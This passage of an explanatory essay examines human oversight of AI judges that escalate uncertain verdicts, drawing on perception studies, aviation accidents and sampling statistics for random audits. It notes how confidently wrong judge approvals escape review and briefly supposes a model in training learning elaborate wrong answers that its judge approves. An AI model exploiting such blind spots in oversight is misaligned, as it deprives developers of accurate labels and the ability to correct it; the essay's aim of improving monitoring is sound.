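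Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found an apparently opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first of seven studies, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer after 200 trials, participants began to call some purple dots blue. Warning them about the change or paying them to stay consistent didn't prevent the effect. When the researchers made blue dots more common, participants became less likely to call a given dot blue.

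The effect also appeared in judgments closer to those of an AI reviewer. In the last study, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. After 96 of them, the researchers reduced the share of unethical proposals for one group. That group then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, while a group whose mix stayed the same did not.

Feedback seems to explain why the two lines of research disagree. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed results from 51 people. Each person did one block in which they learned after every answer whether it was right, and one without this feedback. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely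 changed, so the shift was in how blue a dot had to look before they called it blue.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say yes and try to keep that rate steady, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and try to reduce them. The table applies these findings to a safety reviewer who moves from an ordinary mix of answers to a queue with more harmful ones.

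| | Likely shift on borderline answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer gets no feedback | calls fewer of them harmful | Levari and colleagues tested an increase in blue dots |
| Reviewer gets feedback on each answer | calls more of them harmful | inferred from the effect of a decrease |

Most reviewers probably work without immediate feedback, since a developer that already had the right answers would hardly need reviewers. They are therefore more likely to become too lenient about borderline harm than too strict. But if the judge learns to handle clear cases of harm itself, a smaller share of the queue will be harmful. Reviewers might then start rejecting answers they used to accept, and training on their labels would teach the model the stricter standard.

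These predictions depend on the queue containing more of what the reviewer is looking for. A queue can be full of hard cases without containing more harmful answers, and none of these experiments removed the clear examples from both ends of the scale. The experiments also provide little evidence about preference labels, where the reviewer only decides which of two answers is better.

### Telling reviewers that the AI was unsure

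Knowing that an item was escalated can change a reviewer's verdict. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. An AI model judged whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred to people on about 1% of them. Its predictions were correct for 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, an even wider gap than in the fact-checking study.

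The team then showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people recruited through Prolific. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions: no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note about deferral. Bondi and colleagues think the note may have made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. On photographs the model had got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% in the other conditions.

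A similar message had a harmful effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. An AI estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, it withheld estimates likely to mislead them and displayed a message that it was deferring.

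These clinicians failed to treat 42% of the withheld conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% for clinicians working without AI. The rate of unnecessary treatment stayed about the same. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of AI output about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though everyone in the group had ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not mean this. In an exploratory comparison, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had.

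This result may differ from the camera study's because the clinicians saw only part of the AI's output. They could see its opinion on one disease and a blank for another, while the volunteers had a single question to answer. If an AI judge reports two faults in an answer and defers on a possible third, a reviewer may be less likely to find the third. Escalating the whole answer without any of the judge's findings avoids that risk.

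### What a dashboard can add

Reviewers could learn about the kept items from a dashboard instead of the queue. It could show how many items the pipeline handles, what topics they cover, how confident the judge is and what share it escalates. The developer can measure all of these without knowing which verdicts are right.

The dashboard would help with some of the problems above. A reviewer who knows that the queue holds the least certain 15% of items has a reason not to judge the AI by its record there. Topic counts might show that a fifth of kept items are medical although the queue contains almost none, which would be a good reason to read some of them. But counts can't prompt a new criterion, because nobody will discover the painkiller problem from them. A dashboard that also displays kept outputs for people to read and grade is a form of audit.

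The error rate for the kept items is much harder to estimate. The easiest method is to subtract the judge's average confidence from 100%, but this is accurate only if the judge is well calibrated. On the prose responses that Li and colleagues tested, this method would have given JEV an error rate of 9%, but its error rate against the human labels was 46.5%.

Having an AI judge check the kept verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. The same judge will mostly repeat its own confident errors, and a different one may share them. Suppose a second judge repeats a fraction r of the first judge's errors on kept items and adds none of its own. The two will then disagree on (1 − r) · e_kept of the kept items, where e_kept is the first judge's error rate on those items. If the second judge repeats 40% of the errors in pipeline A and 90% in pipeline B, the dashboard shows a 1.2% disagreement rate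 for both, although the first judge's error rate on kept items is 2% in A and 12% in B.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, calls the broader problem meta-evaluation drift. When AI models evaluate other models' evaluations, their results can come to agree with each other while moving away from human judgment. A shared preference for, say, fluent answers over accurate ones can grow stronger at each level. The survey recommends checking AI judges against human verdicts or results on the task itself. For a dashboard, that means having people label some of the items that were not escalated.

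### Few studies of people who review AI training feedback

Hardly any of this evidence comes from people working through a real escalation queue of AI training feedback. Shi and colleagues collected verdicts from 416 raters on safety-relevant tasks but applied the routing rules afterwards, so none of the raters worked from a queue. Bondi and colleagues did study people who saw only deferred items, but the items were wildlife photographs, and the participants didn't know the model had deferred on all of them.

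The later rounds of the fact-checking experiment come closest. After the first round, Jain and colleagues had raters work on the 611 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower. They measured how accurate the raters were, but not how accurate the raters thought the AI was.

In a final round covering the full set again, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without assistance, up from 75.1% in the first round. The two rounds of low-confidence sentences in between had evidently not ruined the pool's judgment of ordinary ones. But no comparison group practised on an ordinary mix of sentences, and some of the improvement may have come from changes in who took part.

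A developer could test premise 3 more directly by giving some reviewers only escalated items and others a random mix. Both groups would then estimate the judge's error rate on kept items and grade the same set of ordinary outputs.

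## Sudden handoffs of control in aviation, and how far the comparison holds

According to premise 4, reviewers who see only hard cases will judge them badly, like pilots who must suddenly take over from an autopilot. The comparison is partly right, since reviewers can lack context as pilots do, but they have far more time and handle difficult cases far more often. An aviation accident in which the automation stayed on is a closer parallel to the AI's confident errors.

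### What automation leaves people to do

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants that run automatically until something goes wrong and also gives examples from the flight deck. Designers may automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate. These are mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

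Taking over requires skills that operators stop practising once a process is automated. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, and an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. The job is also harder by then, because a process that has gone wrong needs unusual adjustments.

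Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn what works by trying it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills.

An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. An operator in control keeps in mind predictions and decisions that will be useful later, and these take time to build up. Manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act immediately after an automatic system fails can't do that.

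Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to check its decisions.

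The paper is a five-page argument that draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted.

Two of Bainbridge's observations weaken the comparison with reviewers. She noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. She also concluded that people who aren't under time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers". Reviewers working through a busy escalation queue at their own pace are closer to both situations than to an emergency.

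### Air France 447: four minutes from handoff to impact

The best-known case of a failed handoff is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

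| Time (UTC) | Time since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, and the copilot who takes over raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | about 31 seconds | The airspeed on the left display becomes valid again |
| 2:10:51 | 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 2:11:42 | about 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns from his rest |
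| 2:14:28 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilot at the controls mostly kept the nose raised. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, although it sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The initial failure was brief, with the left display showing a wrong airspeed for 29 seconds and the right display for at most 61 seconds. The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds and found that without pilot input the aircraft would have gradually rolled to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The problem was therefore manageable when the autopilot disconnected, and the copilot's inputs made it much worse.

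The handoff was only one of many causes. The aircraft's computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds, but the crew received no clear message about it. A guidance display disappeared and came back several times, and at times it showed commands to raise the nose. Neither copilot had trained at high altitude for unreliable airspeed or for flying the aircraft by hand. The captain had left to rest without giving specific instructions for the storm zone ahead.

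The stall warning was also confusing. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the copilot finally lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action appeared to set it off.

Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing problem and had decided to replace the probes. Air France replaced them on the first of its aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

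The captain's return shows what Bainbridge meant by missing context. He had 10,988 flying hours, but he walked into a cockpit full of alarms, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. To diagnose the problem, he would have had to ask the copilots what had happened, and he had almost no time to do that.

The accident is weaker evidence that the pilots had lost skills, because the BEA mostly describes skills their training had never covered, such as handling the aircraft manually at cruising altitude. But the BEA also criticises the assumption that pilots will still recognise a stall years after their initial training, even though most will come close to one only a few times in a career.

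### Thirteen handoffs that ended safely

The BEA also studied thirteen earlier cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time. All thirteen aircraft stayed within the limits of safe flight, and their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents.

These crews did well without fully understanding the situation. Four of them failed to identify the airspeed problem, and neither the flight data nor the crews' accounts gave any sign that anyone had carried out the official procedure. Most kept the aircraft steady or descended a little, and the readings came back.

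The thirteen cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the investigators chose events with enough data to study. In a similar event in 2003, for which no crew report was available, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the control would go. That flight also recovered. Sudden handoffs can startle people into dangerous reactions, but Air France 447 ended unusually badly.

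In two of the thirteen cases, pilots switched the autopilot back on when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. Ice had affected more than one probe, just as a shared bias can affect more than one AI judge.

### Two accidents in which the automation hid the problem

American Eagle flight 4184 crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994, killing all 68 people on board. The aircraft, an ATR 72 turboprop, had been circling on autopilot in freezing drizzle while waiting to land in Chicago. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a ridge of ice built up behind the part of the wing that the de-icing system could clear. When the crew retracted the flaps, the airflow suddenly forced the ailerons, which control roll, out of position. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled sharply to the right.

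The board blamed the ice, and also blamed the manufacturer and the French regulator for failing to deal properly with a known hazard. But US regulators later told ATR crews not to use the autopilot in severe icing, because it can mask changes in how the aircraft handles. In the end, the ailerons moved so suddenly that it is hard to know how much warning a pilot flying by hand would have had.

Bainbridge had described the general problem eleven years earlier. An automatic controller that keeps correcting for a fault can "camouflage" the fault until it is too large to control. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

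Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died. The Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report traces the accident to the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. When the aircraft was at about 1,950 feet, the altimeter began to show −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used that reading and cut the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown.

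The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked properly. It kept the aircraft on its approach path by raising the nose as the speed fell. Neither the autopilot nor the autothrottle disconnected or alerted the crew that the two altimeter readings differed. The stall warning came at about 460 feet. The first officer started to add power, but the autothrottle was still engaged and returned the levers to idle. The crew didn't restore full power in time.

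This accident also had human and organisational causes. Air traffic control had directed the aircraft onto the approach path from above, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time, and idle power looked normal at first. At 1,000 feet the aircraft wasn't properly set up to land, and the crew should have abandoned the approach. Altimeter faults were common on this type of aircraft, but neither the airline nor Boeing had treated them as a serious danger.

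### Which skills fade

Researchers can't use accident reports to separate lost skill from poor training or bad luck, so they have tested the effects of automation in experiments. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. The researchers attributed this mainly to people passively following the system instead of working the problem out themselves. A slower decision can be fatal in a cockpit, while in an escalation queue it usually just costs a little more money.

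Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

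This partly contradicts Bainbridge's emphasis on fading hand skills, but it makes the comparison with reviewers more worrying, because judging an answer is a purely mental task, like the ones these pilots found difficult. However, the study included only sixteen pilots and compared their skills at one point in time, without tracking anyone's decline.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when it failed. Their performance suffered most when the automation chose what to do rather than only analysing information.

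Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in their fact-checking experiments, where evidence alone helped reviewers but material that included the AI's verdict could mislead them. A reviewer who receives an escalated item with a recommended verdict is in the position that Onnasch and colleagues found most harmful, and the AI is least reliable on these items.

Aviation regulators have responded by requiring or encouraging regular practice. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended that European regulators require exercises in manual handling, including recovery from a stall at high altitude. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. Since 2019, FAA rules have also required airline pilots to train in simulators for full stalls and for manual flight without reliable airspeed readings.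 In guidance issued in 2022, the FAA again asked airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually in normal operations.

### Fact-checkers who improved with practice

In the fact-checking study, the pool of raters was more accurate on the full set after two rounds of low-confidence sentences than before. This is evidence against the idea that reviewing only hard cases weakens people's judgment.

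Raters also improved on the hardest sentences, the 280 that the threshold escalated. Their unaided individual accuracy rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points, to 74.1% in the last round. The gain is a range because Jain and colleagues report the earlier accuracy as 67.3% in their statistical results and 69.3% in a chart.

Greater effort doesn't seem to explain much of this. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided accuracy on the escalated sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

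Raters may have improved partly because they worked more slowly. They averaged about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and 13 in the last. Most groups in the last round also had AI material to read, so these figures don't show how much the unaided group slowed down. Some raters had also practised on fact-checking tasks for other teams, so the study can't isolate the effect of its own practice rounds.

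As the raters got better, search results and quotations stopped helping them, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the escalated sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. People who have learned to check facts well evidently gain little from an AI that is often wrong on these sentences, and it can mislead them.

Practice still made the whole pipeline slightly more accurate. With a majority vote of unaided raters, the hybrid's accuracy rose from 89.3% in the first round to 90.3% in the last. It was 90.5% when raters had search results and quotations, and 88.9% when they had the AI's full output.

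Reviewers could still lose skills. The experiment gave each rater only hours of practice, while the worry about pilots concerns years of disuse. But the results do rule out the simple claim that working on escalated items quickly makes people worse. A developer also can't assume that a review tool that helps people in one test will still help them a few months later.

### Where the comparison with reviewers holds

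Human reviewers of AI judgments can also lack context, though the problem is less severe than in the cockpit. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the raters who had to judge replies without the earlier conversation were in something like the captain's position when he came back to the cockpit. But a conversation doesn't change while someone reads it. The developer can attach the earlier messages, the user's instructions and any sources, and the reviewer can take as long as they need to read them.

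The reviewer's problem becomes more like the captain's when the AI has been working for a long time. Suppose an AI agent has edited 40 files over several hours and a judge is unsure about one change. A reviewer who sees only that change may not notice that it undoes a fix made an hour earlier. The whole history may be available, but reading it could take more time than the developer will pay for.

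The comparison also holds in part for the loss of easy cases. Bainbridge wrote that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. A person who has read many ordinary answers about medicine doses will more easily notice an unusual one. The raters in the fact-checking study had all been able to judge ordinary sentences in the first round, so we can't tell from their improvement how well people would do if they had only ever seen hard cases.

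This matters most for new reviewers. The first people to work on an escalation queue may have labelled thousands of ordinary answers before the AI judge took over, but their replacements may not have. These newer reviewers would be like the later generations of plant operators, who never ran the process by hand. No study discussed here has followed reviewers long enough to show whether this happens.

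A reviewer may also learn less from each case than a plant operator does. An operator who turns a valve sees the process respond, but a reviewer who prefers answer A to answer B usually doesn't find out whether the choice was right. Fact-checking is a partial exception because a search may turn up a source that settles the question, which can't happen when people judge tone or helpfulness. Finding such sources may help explain why fact-checking raters improved even though the only immediate feedback that Jain and colleagues describe was on an opening quiz.

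Instructions can't fully replace this experience. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow procedures and then rely on them to think when the procedures don't cover the situation. A reviewer with a detailed rubric has the same difficulty if the AI judge escalated an item because the rubric doesn't settle it. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the idea to the standard remedies for human error, including training, procedures and further automation, which can worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

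### Where it breaks down

Time pressure is the biggest difference. The crew of Air France 447 had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. In the later rounds of the fact-checking study, raters spent an average of more than four minutes on each sentence, about as long as the aircraft took to fall into the sea. They could also search the web and skip sentences they didn't understand.

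A reviewer also isn't startled by a handoff, because they expect every item in the escalation queue to be difficult. The pilots expected a routine night in cruise, and the BEA attributes the copilot's first excessive movements largely to surprise.

If a reviewer can't reach a verdict, the developer can usually leave the item out of the training data, as the pipeline of Liu and colleagues already does with answers on which its two judges disagree. Bainbridge recommended a similar step, automatic shutdown, for processes where it is simple and cheap, but noted that an aircraft in flight can't be shut down. Leaving out too many items would mean that the model learns little from hard cases, but no single item needs an immediate decision.

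Some uses of AI judges involve time pressure. When a judge scores answers during reinforcement learning, waiting for a person can hold up the training run. If an AI agent needs permission before it deletes a database, somebody may be waiting for the reply. The comparison with pilots is much stronger in these cases than for a batch of preference labels due by the end of the week.

Reviewers also handle far more escalations than pilots handle emergency autopilot disconnections. Suppose a pipeline processes 10,000 items a week and escalates 15% of them. At 13 items an hour, the 1,500 escalated items take about 115 hours to review, enough to keep three reviewers busy. These reviewers get plenty of practice, though they may get tired or bored, like operators in a plant with frequent alarms.

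That can change when the judge improves. If the same pipeline escalates only 1% of its items, those 100 items provide less than eight hours of work a week. Three reviewers would each get under three hours, perhaps spread over medicine, law and computer code. Bainbridge made the same point about the most reliable automated plants, which may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely have to step in.

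She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A developer could similarly have reviewers spend part of each day judging ordinary items without seeing the AI's verdicts. She warned against artificially increasing the rate of failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Seeding a review queue with test items could carry the same risk.

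Premise 4 is therefore plausible for reviewers who have never judged ordinary items, who get few escalations or who have to answer quickly. It is much less convincing for experienced reviewers with a steady supply of work and enough time. The direct evidence, from one fact-checking study, points towards improvement.

### Why a confident error is closer to Turkish 1951

The usual comparison with Air France 447 also doesn't illustrate the main objection to escalation, which is that confident errors never reach a human reviewer. On that flight, the computers detected inconsistent airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnected, much as a disagreement trigger sends an AI judgment to a person. The pilots then handled the situation badly, which makes the flight a good parallel for premise 4.

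On Turkish Airlines 1951, the autothrottle acted on a false height as if it were correct. A second, working altimeter showed a different height, but the mismatch didn't make either system disconnect. The crew had no handoff to respond to until the stall warning, and by then they had very little height left. An AI judge that confidently approves a wrong medicine dose fails in the same way. Clearer explanations, more practice and more time might have saved Air France 447, but they wouldn't prevent this kind of failure.

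American Eagle 4184 is a useful parallel for an escalation that comes too late. Suppose a model in training gradually learns to write elaborate but wrong answers, and the judge confidently approves them for 400 steps. Then the answers become so strange that the judge's confidence falls and reviewers start to see them. By then, the model has learned from thousands of wrong approvals. A reviewer can correct the new labels, but the developer may have to go back to an earlier version of the model.

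In one respect, the pilots of flight 1951 were better off than the reviewers. Their instruments showed the false height, the idle engines and the falling airspeed, so they could have noticed the problem without waiting for an alarm. A reviewer who sees only the escalation queue has no similar way to notice errors in the judgments that were not escalated.

The developer has more time than the pilots had. A wrong label can sit in a dataset for weeks before anyone trains on it, and a training run can usually be stopped and repeated. The developer could use that time to measure the model's answers with an independent score, like the one in *Rubric Dropout*, much as a pilot checks airspeed. But a fall in that score only shows that something is wrong with the judge's approvals. To find out which ones are wrong and why, somebody has to read answers the judge was confident about.

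## Random audits and other ways to reach items that never escalate

If people read every confident answer, the AI judge would save them no work, so the developer has to choose which ones they read. The main remedy is to give every item a known, nonzero chance of human review, however confident the judge is. The simplest version is a random audit, in which people review a random sample of the items that weren't escalated. The developer can then estimate how many errors the rest contain, which reviewers can't work out from the escalated items alone.

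Random audits measure common errors well, but finding rare ones this way requires reviewing many items. The auditors also need to be more accurate than ordinary reviewers tend to be.

### Scaling up from a sample

The two pipelines described earlier each kept 8,500 AI verdicts and sent people identical queues, but 2% of the kept verdicts were wrong in pipeline A and 12% in pipeline B. Suppose both developers now give every kept item a 5% chance of review. Auditors would read about 425 items from each pipeline and find, on average, 8 or 9 errors in A and 51 in B. Each audited item represents 20 kept ones, so the estimates would average 170 and 1,020 errors, which are the true numbers. Chance could easily move the estimated error rate by 1.3 percentage points in A or 3 in B, but that is too little to confuse the two pipelines.

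The same weighting corrected the detection rate in the biopsy example, and statisticians call it inverse-probability weighting. If item i has probability π_i of being reviewed, each error that reviewers find counts 1/π_i times:

estimated errors = sum of 1/π_i over the reviewed items that are wrong.

Escalated items have π = 1 and count once.

The weights are correct only if the software draws the sample and records π. If auditors skip long answers or pick ones that look interesting, nobody knows the selection probabilities.

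In this example, auditing 425 items adds 28% to the work of reviewing the 1,500 escalated items. The percentage would be smaller in a larger pipeline, because the audit's precision depends almost entirely on how many items people read. An audit of 425 items is about as precise for a million kept verdicts as for 8,500.

### How many kept items to read

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, about 7.6% of the verdicts kept by the rule were wrong. If a developer audits 1,500 items from a large pool with that error rate, the margin at 95% confidence is

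1.96 × √(0.076 × 0.924 / 1,500) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points either way. That is precise enough for most decisions about a threshold. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews.

Finding rare faults takes far more draws. If a fault affects one item in 1,000, the chance that n random draws all miss it is 0.999^n, which is 22% for 1,500 draws and about 5% for 3,000. At 13 items an hour, the pace of the later fact-checking rounds, 3,000 reviews take about 230 hours. If auditors recognise the fault only half the time they see it, the developer needs about 6,000 draws for the same 5% chance of missing it.

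If an audit of n randomly drawn items finds no example of a fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 3 in n items.

A developer with a good guess about where a fault lies needs far fewer reviews to find it. Suppose questions about medicine doses make up 1% of the kept items, and the judge approves a wrong dose in a tenth of them, or one kept item in 1,000. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the developer needs about 3,000 reviews when drawing from all the kept items, but only about 30 when drawing from the dose questions. Drawing a minimum number of items from each topic gives some of this benefit without a specific suspicion, as long as the developer weights the topics correctly afterwards.

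These figures assume independent draws. If the developer picks 150 conversations and reviews ten verdicts from each, the errors will tend to cluster by conversation. With m verdicts per conversation and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten verdicts and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, and the margin of 1.3 points widens to 2.2. Drawing one verdict from each of 1,500 conversations avoids this problem.

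Training also makes old audits unreliable, so a developer should spread audits over the training run. At 150 audits a week and an error rate of 7.6%, auditors find about 11 errors a week. If the rate doubles, they find about 23, and the change should be obvious within a week or two. Confirming a rise from 7.6% to 9% would take thousands of audits.

### Reading doubtful items more often

A simple lottery gives a verdict at 0.99 confidence the same chance of review as one at 0.82, although the second is usually more likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to review doubtful items more often and still get an unbiased estimate. For n verdicts, their estimator of the error rate is

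ê = (1/n) × sum of [p_i + (w_i − p_i) × s_i/π_i].

Here p_i is the predicted chance that verdict i is wrong, such as 1 − q. The value of w_i is 1 if the verdict really is wrong and 0 if it is right, and s_i is 1 if a person reviews it and 0 otherwise.

A verdict with p = 0.10 and π = 0.20 adds 0.10 to the sum if nobody reviews it. If a person reviews it and finds it right, it adds 0.10 − 0.10/0.20 = −0.40. If the person finds it wrong, it adds 0.10 + 0.90/0.20 = 4.60. Over many draws, a right verdict adds 0 on average and a wrong one adds 1, so the estimate is correct on average however bad the predictions are, though good predictions make it less noisy.

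The ideal chance of reviewing a verdict is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's mistake. For rare errors, this is close to the square root of the error rate, so verdicts that are wrong nine times as often should have about three times the chance of review. Nobody knows the true error rates in advance, and a developer who relies too heavily on the judge's confidence can do worse than by giving every verdict the same chance of review.

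Suppose 300 of 8,500 kept verdicts are wrong. The 2,000 verdicts with confidence below 0.95 contain 200 of these errors, and the 6,500 above it contain the other 100. The developer can get about 530 reviews. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table sets every p to 0, which leaves only the weighted count of errors.

| Sampling rule | Chance of review below 0.95 | Chance of review above 0.95 | Margin on the 3.5% error rate |
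|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for all | 6.2% | 6.2% | ±1.5 points |
| Strongly favours doubtful items | 20% | 2% | ±1.7 points |
| Half-and-half mix of the two | 13.1% | 4.1% | ±1.4 points |

The second rule finds only about two of the 100 errors above 0.95, and each counts as 50, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimated total by a sixth. If all 300 errors were below 0.95, the same rule's margin would be only ±0.8 points, so it works well when the judge's confidence is a very good guide to its errors.

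Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing in the uniform rule for this reason. This keeps every item's chance of review above zero and limits how much any one error can affect the estimate. When labels arrive one at a time, they give the uniform rule half the weight by default. In the best cases in their tests on survey, census and protein data, the method needed at least 80% fewer labels than a conventional estimate.

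Trusting a model's confidence too much can also make estimates worse on real data. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a Pew survey with a model trained on too little data. Choosing people by the model's uncertainty gave a noisier estimate than choosing them at random. Their method estimates where the model goes wrong, allows for mistakes in that estimate, and picks the mix of the two rules with the smallest expected variance. It gave a less noisy result than either rule alone.

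A developer may also want to compare error rates, for example to see whether the judge is worse on medicine than on law. The best sample for a comparison can differ from the best sample for either rate alone. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, set each item's chance of review to suit the quantity being estimated. They tested this on chest X-rays, comparing how common enlarged hearts were in patients above and below 40. With predictions from an existing model, each expert label was worth up to nearly three labels drawn at random without a model.

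### What confidence-driven sampling did with language models

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to an AI judge in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* They had GPT-4o label online requests for politeness, headlines for their stance on global warming and news articles for political leaning, and state its confidence in each label. As human labels came in, they trained a second program to predict GPT-4o's errors from its stated confidence. They used these predictions to set the chance that a person would label each remaining text.

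The method needed at least 25% fewer human labels to reach a given precision than using human labels alone. With 500 human labels, the gain was equivalent to having 30% to 319% more of them, depending on the question. Combining GPT-4o's labels with a uniform sample of human labels was always less effective than the method, and on both politeness questions it was worse than using human labels alone.

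The headlines show why some human labels on confident items are necessary. Gligorić and colleagues asked whether headlines containing words such as "expert" or "proven" were more likely to express the view that global warming is a serious concern. Based on GPT-4o's labels alone, they were more likely to; based on the human labels, they were less likely to. Yet GPT-4o's labels matched human labels better on this task than on the other two. A developer looking at overall agreement would not have noticed that the model's mistakes were lopsided enough to reverse the conclusion.

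The method assumes that the human labels are correct and that the texts all come from the same stable source. Both assumptions are doubtful for a model in training. The result is also an average or a comparison for the whole collection, which can hide a fault that occurs in one item in 1,000.

### A guarantee that rests on human labels

A developer can look for a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit, instead of setting the threshold first and measuring the error rate afterward. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., 2025) does this for AI judges that compare two answers. Its system starts with a cheap AI judge, escalates doubtful pairs to stronger AI judges and gives no verdict if the strongest is also unsure. A developer could send the undecided pairs to human reviewers.

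The threshold comes from a sample of pairs with human labels, 500 in the main tests. The procedure starts with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on the pairs above it. It then calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given that count. It repeats these steps with slightly lower thresholds until that rate exceeds the limit.

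For example, suppose the limit on disagreement is 10% and 300 pairs lie above a threshold. With 20 disagreements, the upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 24, the observed rate is only 8%, but the upper bound is just over 10%, so the threshold fails. The procedure gives a 90% chance that the kept verdicts will agree with people at the target rate or better.

The margin for bad luck matters a lot. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system gave a verdict on 56% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 with the lowest threshold that reached 90% in the sample met the target in only 47.5% of splits, and treating GPT-4's own probabilities as accurate met it in 42%. The judges are old models, but the statistical method doesn't depend on which model is used.

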